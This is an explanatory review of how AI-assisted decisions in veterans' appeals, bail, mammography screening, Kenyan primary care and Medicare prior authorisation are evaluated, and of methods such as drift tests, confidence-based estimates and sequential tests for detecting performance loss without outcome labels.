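The internal accuracy rate is 94%, because the reviewers count only the 60 undebatable errors. The court sends back 80% of the appealed decisions, including 76% (65 of 85) of those the reviewers would have passed. By the court's standard, 40% of all the decisions are defective. The 40% is only an illustration, because other combinations would also fit the real figures.

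If the Board's judges stopped making undebatable errors, its accuracy rate would rise from 94% to 100%, but the court would still send back at least 65 decisions. The rate would stay at 94% even if the judges' explanations got much worse.

The programme could still have prevented some returns by getting the undebatable errors fixed, but it had no appreciable effect, which suggests that it rarely did. Perhaps judges ignored the memos, or perhaps the court found other errors in the corrected decisions. A typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits and many legal issues, so a decision can usually go wrong in more than one way. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because correcting errors conflicted with meeting the accuracy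 target.

GAO's later review found many of the same problems. In the 2022 financial year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled draft decisions under the newer of two appeals procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. From the 2019 to the 2022 financial year, the court sent back more than 80% of the cases it received, at least in part. The Board had lost the original error counts for two of those four years. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board also didn't track whether judges corrected the errors before it sent decisions to veterans.

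The Board reasonably objects to treating the court's figure as an error rate. Its officials told GAO that judging whether an explanation is adequate is subjective, and its annual report says that the court rarely reverses a decision outright. Many cases return to the Board by agreement between the two sides' lawyers, without a judge examining them. Court officials replied that these agreements generally acknowledge a factual or legal error or a need for more information. Still, a badly explained denial may be correct, and neither the 91.9% nor the 80% shows how many veterans did not get benefits they were owed.

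This matters for AI-assisted decisions because language models are good at writing explanations. If the Board's judges used a model to write fuller reasons, the court might send back far fewer decisions even if every veteran received the same benefits as before.

### A risk score for bail decisions

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature, without an upfront payment, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that uses age and nine facts about criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula turns the predictions into a recommendation for signature release or cash bail.

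In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA in each case. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case, even when the judge didn't see it. They also developed the method that D'Amour describes for comparing decisions with and without AI advice.

The judge can err by releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Court records show how often the first mistake happens, but selective labels hide how often the second does. The rate of unnecessary bail is therefore unknown in both groups, but randomisation reveals the difference between them, as with the loan officers. If the judge correctly releases two more people in every 100 when the PSA is available, the judge must also impose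 unnecessary bail on two fewer.

Among 1,891 first arrests, showing the judge the PSA made no statistically significant difference to unnecessary bail, to releases followed by a new arrest, or to the two combined. The judge followed the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often with the PSA, but still went against it in roughly 30% of cases.

These interim data cover about 40% of the cases in the experiment, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, although the researchers call the estimates relatively precise. With about 945 cases in each group, a simple comparison of total errors has a margin of roughly seven percentage points either way, if the judge releases about three-quarters of defendants. The researchers adjusted for defendants' characteristics, which narrows that margin somewhat. Even if the PSA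 changed 5.6 decisions in every 100 and every change corrected a mistake, the effect might not have reached significance.

The experiment is more informative about overrides. A court that had no outcomes yet might use the judge's agreement with the PSA as an early signal of quality, and that signal improved when the PSA was introduced. But the researchers found that following the PSA every time would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did. They could calculate only a range for the difference, because the PSA was never used alone to make decisions, but every value in that range meant more unnecessary bail. Pressing the judge to agree more often would have improved the signal while making unnecessary bail more common.

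The judge's decisions were clearly better overall than the PSA's if an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower weights, the data did not show which was better.

### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a trial of AI-supported mammography, randomised about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

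The number of cancers found at screening is known within weeks of a scan, but the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between scans, is not known until the next scan is due. That wait is usually 18 to 24 months in Sweden, compared with three years in England.

| Date | Months since the first scan | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 0 | Screening begins |
| December 2022 | 20 | Last women enter the trial |
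| August 2023 | 28 | First results on cancers found at screening |
| December 2024 | 44 | Two years have passed since the last scans |
| February 2025 | 46 | Full results on cancers found at screening |
| January 2026 | 57 | Results on interval cancers |

About 24 of the 37 months between the last scans and the final result were spent waiting for cancers to be diagnosed. The other 13 were spent collecting the diagnoses, analysing them and publishing the result. A screening service with direct access to a cancer registry could shorten those 13 months, but not the wait for diagnoses.

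The trial's first results covered 80,033 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For the whole trial, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000, a statistically significant increase of 29%. The AI group also needed 44% fewer scan readings.

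Finding more cancers at screening may not benefit patients, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm and others might have been found at the next screening in time for equally good treatment. If AI support finds cancers that would otherwise have surfaced between screenings, these interval cancers should become less common.

Interval cancers were less common with AI in the MASAI trial, but the difference was smaller than the early results might have suggested. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% fewer. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as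 MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a real reduction of 12%.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Most of it comes from the early signal, the number of cancers found at screening, so sensitivity is not stronger evidence about missed cancers than the interval-cancer rate. The published rates imply about 339 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and about 264 and 93 in the standard group. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. The extra cancers found at screening therefore account for roughly 70% of the improvement, and they raise sensitivity whether or not finding them helped patients.

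By these counts, AI support led to about 75 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if both differences are real, a service that assumed each extra cancer found prevented one interval cancer would have overestimated the reduction in interval cancers almost sevenfold. The early results correctly indicated that AI support was not missing more cancers overall, which was the main safety concern, and they were available two and a half years before the final result. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

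### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but need not act on it.

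In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. They randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to work with or without the tool. It ran silently for those without it, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. OpenAI, which makes the tool's language model, funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors.

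A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. Clinic staff phoned patients eight days after the visit to ask how they felt, but about 60% of patients have no answer on record. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

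The size of the improvement depended on who or what was judging.

| Measure | Judged by | Reduction with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended with a red alert unresolved | AI Consult | About 50% |
| Treatment errors | GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model | 21.5% |
| Treatment errors | Doctors | 12.7% |
| Patients not feeling better | Patients | About 12%, not significant |

These measures cover different things, so they needn't agree exactly. But the largest improvement was in the tool's own alerts. Clinicians could see these alerts, and Penda used them to rank clinicians against their colleagues. Korom and colleagues suggest that the language model's ratings may exaggerate the benefit for a related reason, since a language model also checked the clinicians' notes during the visit.

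This problem affects the doctors' ratings less, but it still matters because they also judged the care from the notes. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were longer, at about 600 characters compared with 490. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer could look careless, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The doctors also agreed only modestly with one another about which visits contained an error.

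The phone calls don't show that the ratings were misleading. The raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI, yet only 4.3% of patients were not feeling better, so most of these errors can't have had a noticeable effect within eight days. With AI, the share not feeling better fell to about 3.8%, as expected if poor recoveries fell in proportion to treatment errors. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 24,000 answers in each group, and the study had fewer than 8,000.

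One of the patient measures looked better when prescribing was worse. Among patients whom the raters thought had received inappropriate medication, 7.9% sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues think this depended on whether patients got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that treated seeking care elsewhere as a sign of poor care would reward unnecessary prescriptions.

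Staff filed seven incident reports in the AI group and five in the other, with one death in each, too few for a useful comparison. The individual cases were more useful because reviewers could check what the tool had advised. They found no case in which its advice had caused harm, and three in each group in which following its alerts might have prevented harm.

### The second Kenyan trial

A later trial at Penda measured patients' outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days between April and July 2025. Experts judged which patients had treatment failure, and only about 1% of patients were lost to follow-up.

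Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit or a harm.

The direction probably changed because the study randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison was biased against the AI group. Even a randomised study can need case-mix adjustment when it randomises a hundred clinicians and measures outcomes for thousands of patients.

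Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits again preferred the AI group's records. The odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. More specific checks of what clinicians did, such as whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, found no clear difference. Those checks covered far fewer patients (315 for antibiotics), so they could have missed a real difference.

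Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. In Wisconsin, by contrast, following the recommendation every time would have led to more unnecessary bail. A high override rate may therefore mean that people are ignoring good advice or rejecting bad advice, and an organisation has to examine the cases to find out which.

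A larger trial could settle whether patients benefit, but it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths. Another option is to improve the early measure. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), doctors at two Nigerian clinics examined and treated the same patients as the health workers whose plans they were assessing, without knowing which plans AI had influenced. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions. Doctors who see the patients can notice symptoms that the health workers didn't record, and laboratory results don't depend on the quality of the notes.

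### When an early measure stood in for a late one

Cancers found at screening were the most successful stand-in, though they predicted the direction of the later result much better than its size. It probably helped that a laboratory confirms each cancer from a tissue sample, so neither the AI system nor the radiologist's report determines the answer, and that a cancer found at screening is the same kind of event as an interval cancer, only found earlier. The Board's accuracy rate had neither advantage, because its own staff decided what counted as an error and used a different standard from the court's. The expert ratings in Kenya fall between the two, and the trials were too small to show whether better ratings led to better health.

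An early measure can identify the worse decisions and still be a poor measure of change. In the first Kenyan study, the doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green mark, so the alerts were a sensible way to choose which visits to review. But unresolved alerts fell by half while the doctors' count of diagnostic errors fell by only 16%, so a manager who tracked progress by the alerts would have greatly overestimated the improvement. For diagnostic tests, the alerts didn't identify the worse decisions, since the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

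An insurer can check its own records for the Board's problem without running an experiment. It needs to link each internal review to any later appeal, then compare the reversal rate for denials its reviewers passed with the rate for denials they criticised but the insurer issued unchanged. Suppose patients appeal 200 of the first kind and 50 of the second. If outside reviewers reverse 40 of the 200 (20%) and 30 of the 50 (60%), the internal reviewers are catching much of what matters on appeal. If the outside reviewers instead reverse 150 and 38 (about 75% of each), the insurer can't use its accuracy score to predict which denials will survive an appeal, however high the score is.

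## Replays of past data: detecting problems before outcomes arrive

A replay tests an early-warning method on old records whose outcomes are now known. Researchers run the method through the records in date order, giving it only the information staff would have had on each date. They then compare its alarms with the outcomes to measure how long it took to detect any real drop in the AI system's accuracy and to identify false alarms, raised when accuracy had not fallen.

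Replays are inexpensive to run and put no patient at risk, but they tend to make detectors look better than they are, because researchers usually know when the trouble began and can adjust the settings until the detector catches it. A replay also can't show whether acting on the alarms would have helped, because nobody acted on them at the time.

The detectors below need no labels once they are running. They work from the cases an AI system receives, the outputs it produces, or both.

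### Input-drift tests

An input-drift test compares recent cases with older ones. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the rule for an alarm as

*δ*(*P*ref, *P*cur) > *ε*

where *P*ref is the distribution of cases in a reference period, *P*cur is the distribution in the current window, *δ* measures the difference between them and *ε* is the threshold.

For a single numeric variable such as age, a common choice of *δ* is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two periods in the share of cases below any given value. Suppose 40% of patients were under 60 last year and 55% are this month, and no other age gives a larger gap. With 500 patients in each group, chance would produce a gap above about 8.6 percentage points only 5% of the time, so the 15-point gap triggers an alarm. With 100 patients in each group, the threshold rises to about 19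 points, so the same gap would not trigger an alarm.

Images and full medical records contain too many numbers to test one by one. Researchers usually compress each case into a shorter list of numbers and compare the reference and current lists with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. They set the threshold for a significant difference by repeatedly regrouping the cases at random. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) pooled 200 reference X-rays with 200 current ones and made 999 random splits of the pool into two groups of 200. If nine of the random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9) ÷ (1 + 999), or 0.01.

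The time windows vary considerably. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a 14-day window for hospital records because the average patient stayed just under two weeks. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) leaves a gap between its two periods, partly so that the same patient would not appear in both.

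| | What the test compares | Window | Alarm if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subasri and colleagues | The model's outputs | 14 days, moved forward daily | 0.05, or 0.01 to trigger retraining |
| Kore and colleagues | X-ray images and the model's outputs | 500 images from each of two 30-day periods, 30 days apart | 0.05 |
| Badea and colleagues | The model's internal representation of each image, or its outputs | 200 images in each group | 0.05 |

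Testing outputs can be as simple as counting them. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. It describes a software update to mammography equipment that tripled recall rates in an evaluation of an AI system, although the AI had not changed. If a clinic screens 100 women a day and its AI normally flags five, a jump to 15 would stand out within a day or two, years before interval cancers could be fully counted.

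Changes in a subgroup are harder to detect if nobody records what defines it. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of an eye-screening algorithm validated at many sites. Hospitals then use it mainly where image quality is poor. Staff can't track the share of poor images directly unless the data include image quality.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

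If an AI system gives a confidence with each prediction, the average confidence can be used to estimate how far accuracy has fallen. A drift test doesn't provide this estimate.

| Prediction | Confidence | Chance that the true answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The average confidence is 3.25 ÷ 4, so the expected accuracy is 81%. In 1,000 similar predictions, about 188 would be wrong. The last column also gives an estimate of sensitivity. The expected number of true yes answers is 2.15, and the two yes predictions should account for 1.70 of them, or 79%.

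These estimates hold only if the confidences are calibrated. If the system is overconfident and its predictions at 0.90 and above are right only 70% of the time, expected accuracy is 70% while average confidence remains 81%.

Calibration is often the first thing to drift. Guan and colleagues describe seven models for predicting kidney injury whose calibration got worse over nine years, even though they still ranked patients about as well as before. They also note that a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk at one where 20% do. An accuracy estimate based on that model's confidence would then be wrong too.

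Researchers therefore correct the confidences using older, labelled cases. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model was right in 85% of the labelled cases and 85% of them had a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 78% of this month's cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy for the month is 78%.

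*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested this and other corrections on estimates of sensitivity and precision (the share of positive predictions that are right). In one comparison on artificially altered photographs of everyday objects, estimates from raw confidence were off by 40 percentage points on average. A single threshold reduced the error to 17 points, and a separate threshold for each type of object reduced it to 8.5. An average error of 8.5 points is still too large to reliably detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

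Another approach reweights old results to match the new mix of cases. Suppose a model was right for 95% of patients under 65 and 75% of older patients, and the older group has grown from 20% to 50% of all patients. The model's expected accuracy falls from 91% to 85%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation commonly assumes only the mix of cases has changed, not the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also makes this assumption.

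A hospital that knows which change is coming can prepare by simulating it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated how chest X-rays would differ with another scanner or another group of patients, measured the change in a classifier's performance, and compared it with the change on real images. The simulated and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, against 0.30 for the best of the older methods. The method was less accurate at ranking shifts by severity. Kendall's *τ* was 0.49, which means it ordered two randomly chosen shifts correctly only about three times in four. Changes in the patients were harder to predict than changes of scanner because their effects were smaller and more variable. The method also can't help with a change that nobody thought to simulate.

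### Disagreement between models

Hospitals often can't inspect the AI products they buy, and some products give only a yes or no, with no confidence score. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a way to monitor such products called the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which runs five other models on the same scan and counts how many agree with the product.

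In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain and used them to monitor an FDA-cleared commercial system. They tested the combination on 2,919 head scans.

| | Commercial system right | Commercial system wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
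| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but in 138 of the 592 errors (23%), all six models agreed on the wrong answer. Most of these scans misled the models because they showed either a very subtle bleed or something that closely resembled one. Fang and colleagues worry that such agreement could give doctors false confidence. The published counts imply that 532 of the 592 errors were missed bleeds, and that the models were unanimous in 117 of those.

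How much disagreement should trigger a warning depends on whether the commercial system reported a bleed. When it did, the researchers advised less confidence in the result if no more than two of the five models agreed. When it reported no bleed, they advised this only if all five disagreed. The second rule worked well where 30% of patients had a bleed. Where only 5% did, the researchers considered the burden of false alarms too high for the gain in accuracy. Many hospitals might accept that burden, since the researchers' figures imply three or four unnecessary reviews for every missed bleed that a radiologist would correct, assuming the radiologist is always right.

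Fang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also track the level of agreement over weeks or months to detect drift. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed an alarm of this kind, designed to go off for harmful changes but not harmless ones. Their method creates many slightly different versions of a model's final layer, all consistent with the training data. For each batch of cases, it records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the original model. Repeating this on many batches of ordinary past cases gives the normal range, and the alarm goes off when a new batch's rate exceeds, say, 95% of the past rates. The team tested the method on data that included predictions of death among hospital patients. Unlike the Stanford method, it requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital couldn't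 use it on a commercial product that doesn't allow such access.

### Sequential tests

Repeated testing, like testing many subgroups, raises the chance of a false alarm. If each weekly test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, a team has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Testing once at the end of the year would keep the risk at 5%, but the team wouldn't learn of a January fault until December.

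Sequential tests let a team check after every case while limiting the total risk of a false alarm. One simple method allows a 2.5% risk at the first check, 1.25% at the second, and half the previous risk at each later check. The total never exceeds 5%, however many checks the team makes, but each later check requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

Better methods use the same 5% chance of a false alarm more efficiently. They use a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true value. The team can check the results at any time and stop at the first alarm without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%. A cumulative sum chart, by contrast, will eventually produce a false alarm.

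Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted such a test for use without labels, in three steps:

1. Train a second model on labelled cases to estimate how large the first model's error will be on each case.
2. Choose a cut-off for the estimated error that picks out as many high-error cases as possible, while no more than about a fifth of the cases it flags have low errors.
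3. Track the share of new cases above the cut-off, and raise an alarm when the lower confidence limit for that share exceeds the normal rate of high errors plus a tolerance.

The second model can be useful even if it predicts errors poorly. In tests on data such as house prices and credit records, these models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet they flagged 40% to 90% of the high-error cases. After the researchers changed the data, false alarms usually made up no more than a quarter of the flagged cases, but sometimes reached 40%. The limit on false alarms depends on wrongly flagged cases not becoming more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this condition doesn't always hold exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

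The test also uses the average since monitoring began, so a fault that starts late takes longer to detect. Suppose 10% of cases normally have high errors, a fault raises this to 20%, and the tolerance is two points. The running average reaches 12% after another 250 cases if the fault begins after 1,000 cases, but takes another 2,500 if it begins after 10,000. Restarting the test every few months would avoid the problem, but each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm.

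### What no label-free method can detect

Suppose an AI system diagnoses diabetes whenever a blood sugar measure is 6.5% or higher. The official guideline uses the same cut-off, so the system is always right. The guideline then lowers the cut-off to 6.0%, and 150 of every 1,000 patients fall between the two values. The system's accuracy immediately drops from 100% to 85%, although the new guideline doesn't affect the patients, their blood tests or the system's outputs.

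A label-free detector bases its alarm on the inputs and on things that can be calculated from them, such as the system's outputs, its confidence or the predictions of other models. None of these depends on the guideline. The chance of an alarm must therefore be the same under both guidelines:

P(alarm | new guideline) = P(alarm | old guideline)

If the detector had a 5% risk of a false alarm before, it has a 5% chance of catching the real fault now. This is true however the detector works, so a better algorithm or more unlabelled cases wouldn't help. An insurer has the same problem when Medicare changes a coverage rule, because the right answers change but the requests look the same.

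New guidelines often change the input data. For example, doctors may start to order different tests, which an input-drift test could detect. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) also notes that, with further assumptions, detection without labels isn't limited to changes in the inputs.

Black-box shift estimation is an example. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. When 10% of patients have the disease, it flags 17% of all patients. If it starts to flag 24% of all patients, and still flags the same shares of sick and healthy patients, the disease must have become twice as common. But the model would also flag 24% if 10% of patients still had the disease and a new scanner had made it flag about 18% of healthy patients. The overall share isn't enough to tell these two causes apart, although a small labelled sample could be.

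Rotalinti and colleagues recommend performance measures such as accuracy for detecting concept drift, and these require labels.

### Replays of hospital records and X-rays

Subasri and colleagues had records of 143,049 patients admitted to seven hospitals in Toronto between 2010 and August 2020. They trained a model on the years up to 2018 to predict, every 24 hours, whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They then replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 one day at a time.

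A comparison of all the pandemic patients with earlier ones found no shift. With a 14-day window, the test detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and roughly two to six weeks after Ontario's lockdown began in mid-March. An ordinary check of the model's accuracy might have come only a few weeks later, because deaths within two weeks become known fairly quickly. An alarm that doesn't need outcome data saves much more time when outcomes take years.

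The test also responded when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests used to detect heart failure and blood clots. Those changes reduced the model's AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and one of them reduced it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. An upgrade to a third blood test, for heart damage, produced no detectable shift at two other hospitals. The study matched several alarms to real losses in performance, but it did not estimate what share of the daily alarms were false.

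Its most striking result is hard to accept at face value: during the pandemic, retraining the model after each alarm reportedly raised its AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model must have averaged 0.56 or less, at best slightly better than guessing. Yet the reported AUCs for the disease groups examined ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 on test data from 2019 and 2020. The researchers also tuned the alarm threshold and retraining schedule for the best results, so a hospital using them on new data should expect a smaller benefit. Even if the alarm works without labels, retraining the model requires them.

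The earlier study by Kore and colleagues covered 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a hospital group near Toronto between 2016 and 2020. Their detector identified both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. Some delay was inevitable because the detector compared 30-day periods and waited longer if there were fewer than 500 images.

The model's AUC hardly changed. By that measure the alarm was false, although the change in the patients was real and obvious to radiologists. The AUC may have been too narrow a test, because it measured how well the model recognised 14 general findings that did not include COVID-19, using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues argue that an alarm is still useful as a prompt to re-evaluate a model.

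They also changed the mix of patients artificially to see how large a shift the detector needed to respond. With 500 images in each group, it missed the change even when extra men made up half of the new group. With 4,000 images, it responded once the extra men made up 40%. It responded to an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 but needed an extra 30% of patients over 65. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and even then it could miss a considerable rise in older patients.

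### Harmful and harmless drift

Real records rarely contain enough separate shifts in the data to show how often a model has got worse when an alarm goes off. Badea and colleagues created their own shifts by altering 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. They ran each version through two public models. One alarm used the models' internal representation of the images, and the other used their outputs for five diseases.

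They also constructed six harmless changes, which altered the internal representation but left every output the same.

| Alarms | Internal representation | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tests on altered images | 58 (97%) | 31 (52%) |
| 6 changes that left every output intact | 6 | 0 |
| 60 tests on unaltered images | 3 | 3 |

Both alarms had false-alarm rates close to the intended 5% on unaltered images, so both worked properly by the usual statistical standard. But the alarm on internal representations went off for all six harmless changes, correctly detecting that something had changed each time.

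In the tests on altered images, alarms corresponded only loosely to losses. The models' calibration got worse in 38 of the 60 tests and improved in 22. The first alarm went off in 58 tests, so at least 20 of its alarms, about a third, accompanied an improvement.

The size of a change in the outputs was more informative than the alarm, but only about some kinds of performance loss. The average change in predicted probabilities accounted for 97% of the variation in the Brier score (the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome) but only 40% of the variation in lost AUC. When Badea and colleagues used this change to predict the loss of AUC for new kinds of alteration, the errors were 63% larger than if they had guessed the average loss. The internal representation was a poor predictor of the Brier score but the best predictor of lost AUC. A monitoring team therefore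 has to decide which kind of failure it cares about before it chooses a signal.

The alterations were artificial, and both models missed the minimum accuracy the researchers had set in advance (AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, against a required 0.75). However, two more accurate models showed the same pattern, and the first alarm went off for 57 of 60 altered sets and all six harmless changes.

### Formal tests and their assumptions

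Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor AI through formal hypothesis tests. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive. A formal test has a stated risk of a false alarm, and anyone with the same data can reproduce the result. A model that continually retrains itself offers neither advantage, because it keeps changing and can get worse without anyone noticing.

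They propose testing in two stages. The first looks for any change in the data. The second asks whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount *τ*, with the null hypothesis

*M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*

where *M*₀ and *M*₁ are the performance before and after deployment. The tolerance prevents pointless alarms in large datasets. With 100,000 cases in each period, a fall in accuracy from 90.0% to 89.6% is statistically significant, but it would not trigger an alarm if *τ* were three points. The second stage needs labels, so a label-free alarm at the first stage can tell a hospital when to pay for them.

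The main objection to these tests is that they assume cases within each period are independent, which hospital cases rarely are. Patients return, outbreaks spread, and one doctor's habits affect hundreds of records. If a hospital tests 1,000 daily records, five from each of 200 patients, and records from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the records contain about as much information as 333 independent ones. A one-sided test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would then give them about 17% of the time. Shuffling the records solves this only if each patient's records stay together.

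Dolin and colleagues make a similar criticism of a rival approach, conformal prediction, saying its assumptions are fragile in healthcare because correlations over time and within sites are pervasive. They acknowledge that their own framework assumes independence within each period and leave more realistic versions to future work. They also concede that tests lose power when each case contains many measurements, and that a hospital usually can't verify whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same.

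These weaknesses make the advertised false-alarm rate hard to trust, but the test is still worth using. A hospital can run it over past periods in which nothing went wrong and set the threshold based on how often it raises a false alarm. This requires many such periods. In one check, Badea and colleagues had two false alarms in 30 windows, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 22%. A hospital that uses non-overlapping two-week windows collects only 26 a year.

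## Monitoring in live programmes: overrides, audits and process signals

In a live programme, unlike a replay of past data, someone can act on an alarm in time to help. Medicare's WISeR pilot is an unusually well-documented example. Since January 2026, six technology companies have used AI to review requests for 13 services in traditional Medicare, such as steroid injections for back pain. Each company covers one state: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas or Washington.

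Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), doctors can ask for approval before they treat a patient, or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. A clinician must confirm every denial of a request but does not have to confirm approvals. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes automatic approval "wherever possible" as an aim.

### The planned measures

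Before the pilot began, CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) listed the measures CMS planned to use. The waiting times in the table are rough estimates, except for the 120 days.

| Measure | Time until CMS could know it |
|---|---|
| Processing times, approvals and denials | Days |
| Audits of decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria | Weeks |
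| Surveys of doctors and patients | Weeks to months |
| Refused requests that doctors resubmit, and the results | Up to 120 days, plus the review |
| Appeals and their results | Months |
| Surgery or new painkillers in place of the refused treatment | Months |
| Emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths | Months to years |

CMS decided that measuring clinical quality separately for each service was infeasible, partly because some services have no validated measure. It chose broad outcomes instead, which have the same weakness as hospital mortality ratios. Most hospital stays and deaths among older people are unrelated to a refused back injection, so even a serious fault might barely change the totals.

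### What a denial earns

A company earns money only from denials. For each refused request that stands, CMS pays

payment = average Medicare spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's existing contractors were already refusing on medical grounds. If a treatment usually costs Medicare $4,000 and the discount is 3%, a denial earns the company $970 at full quality.

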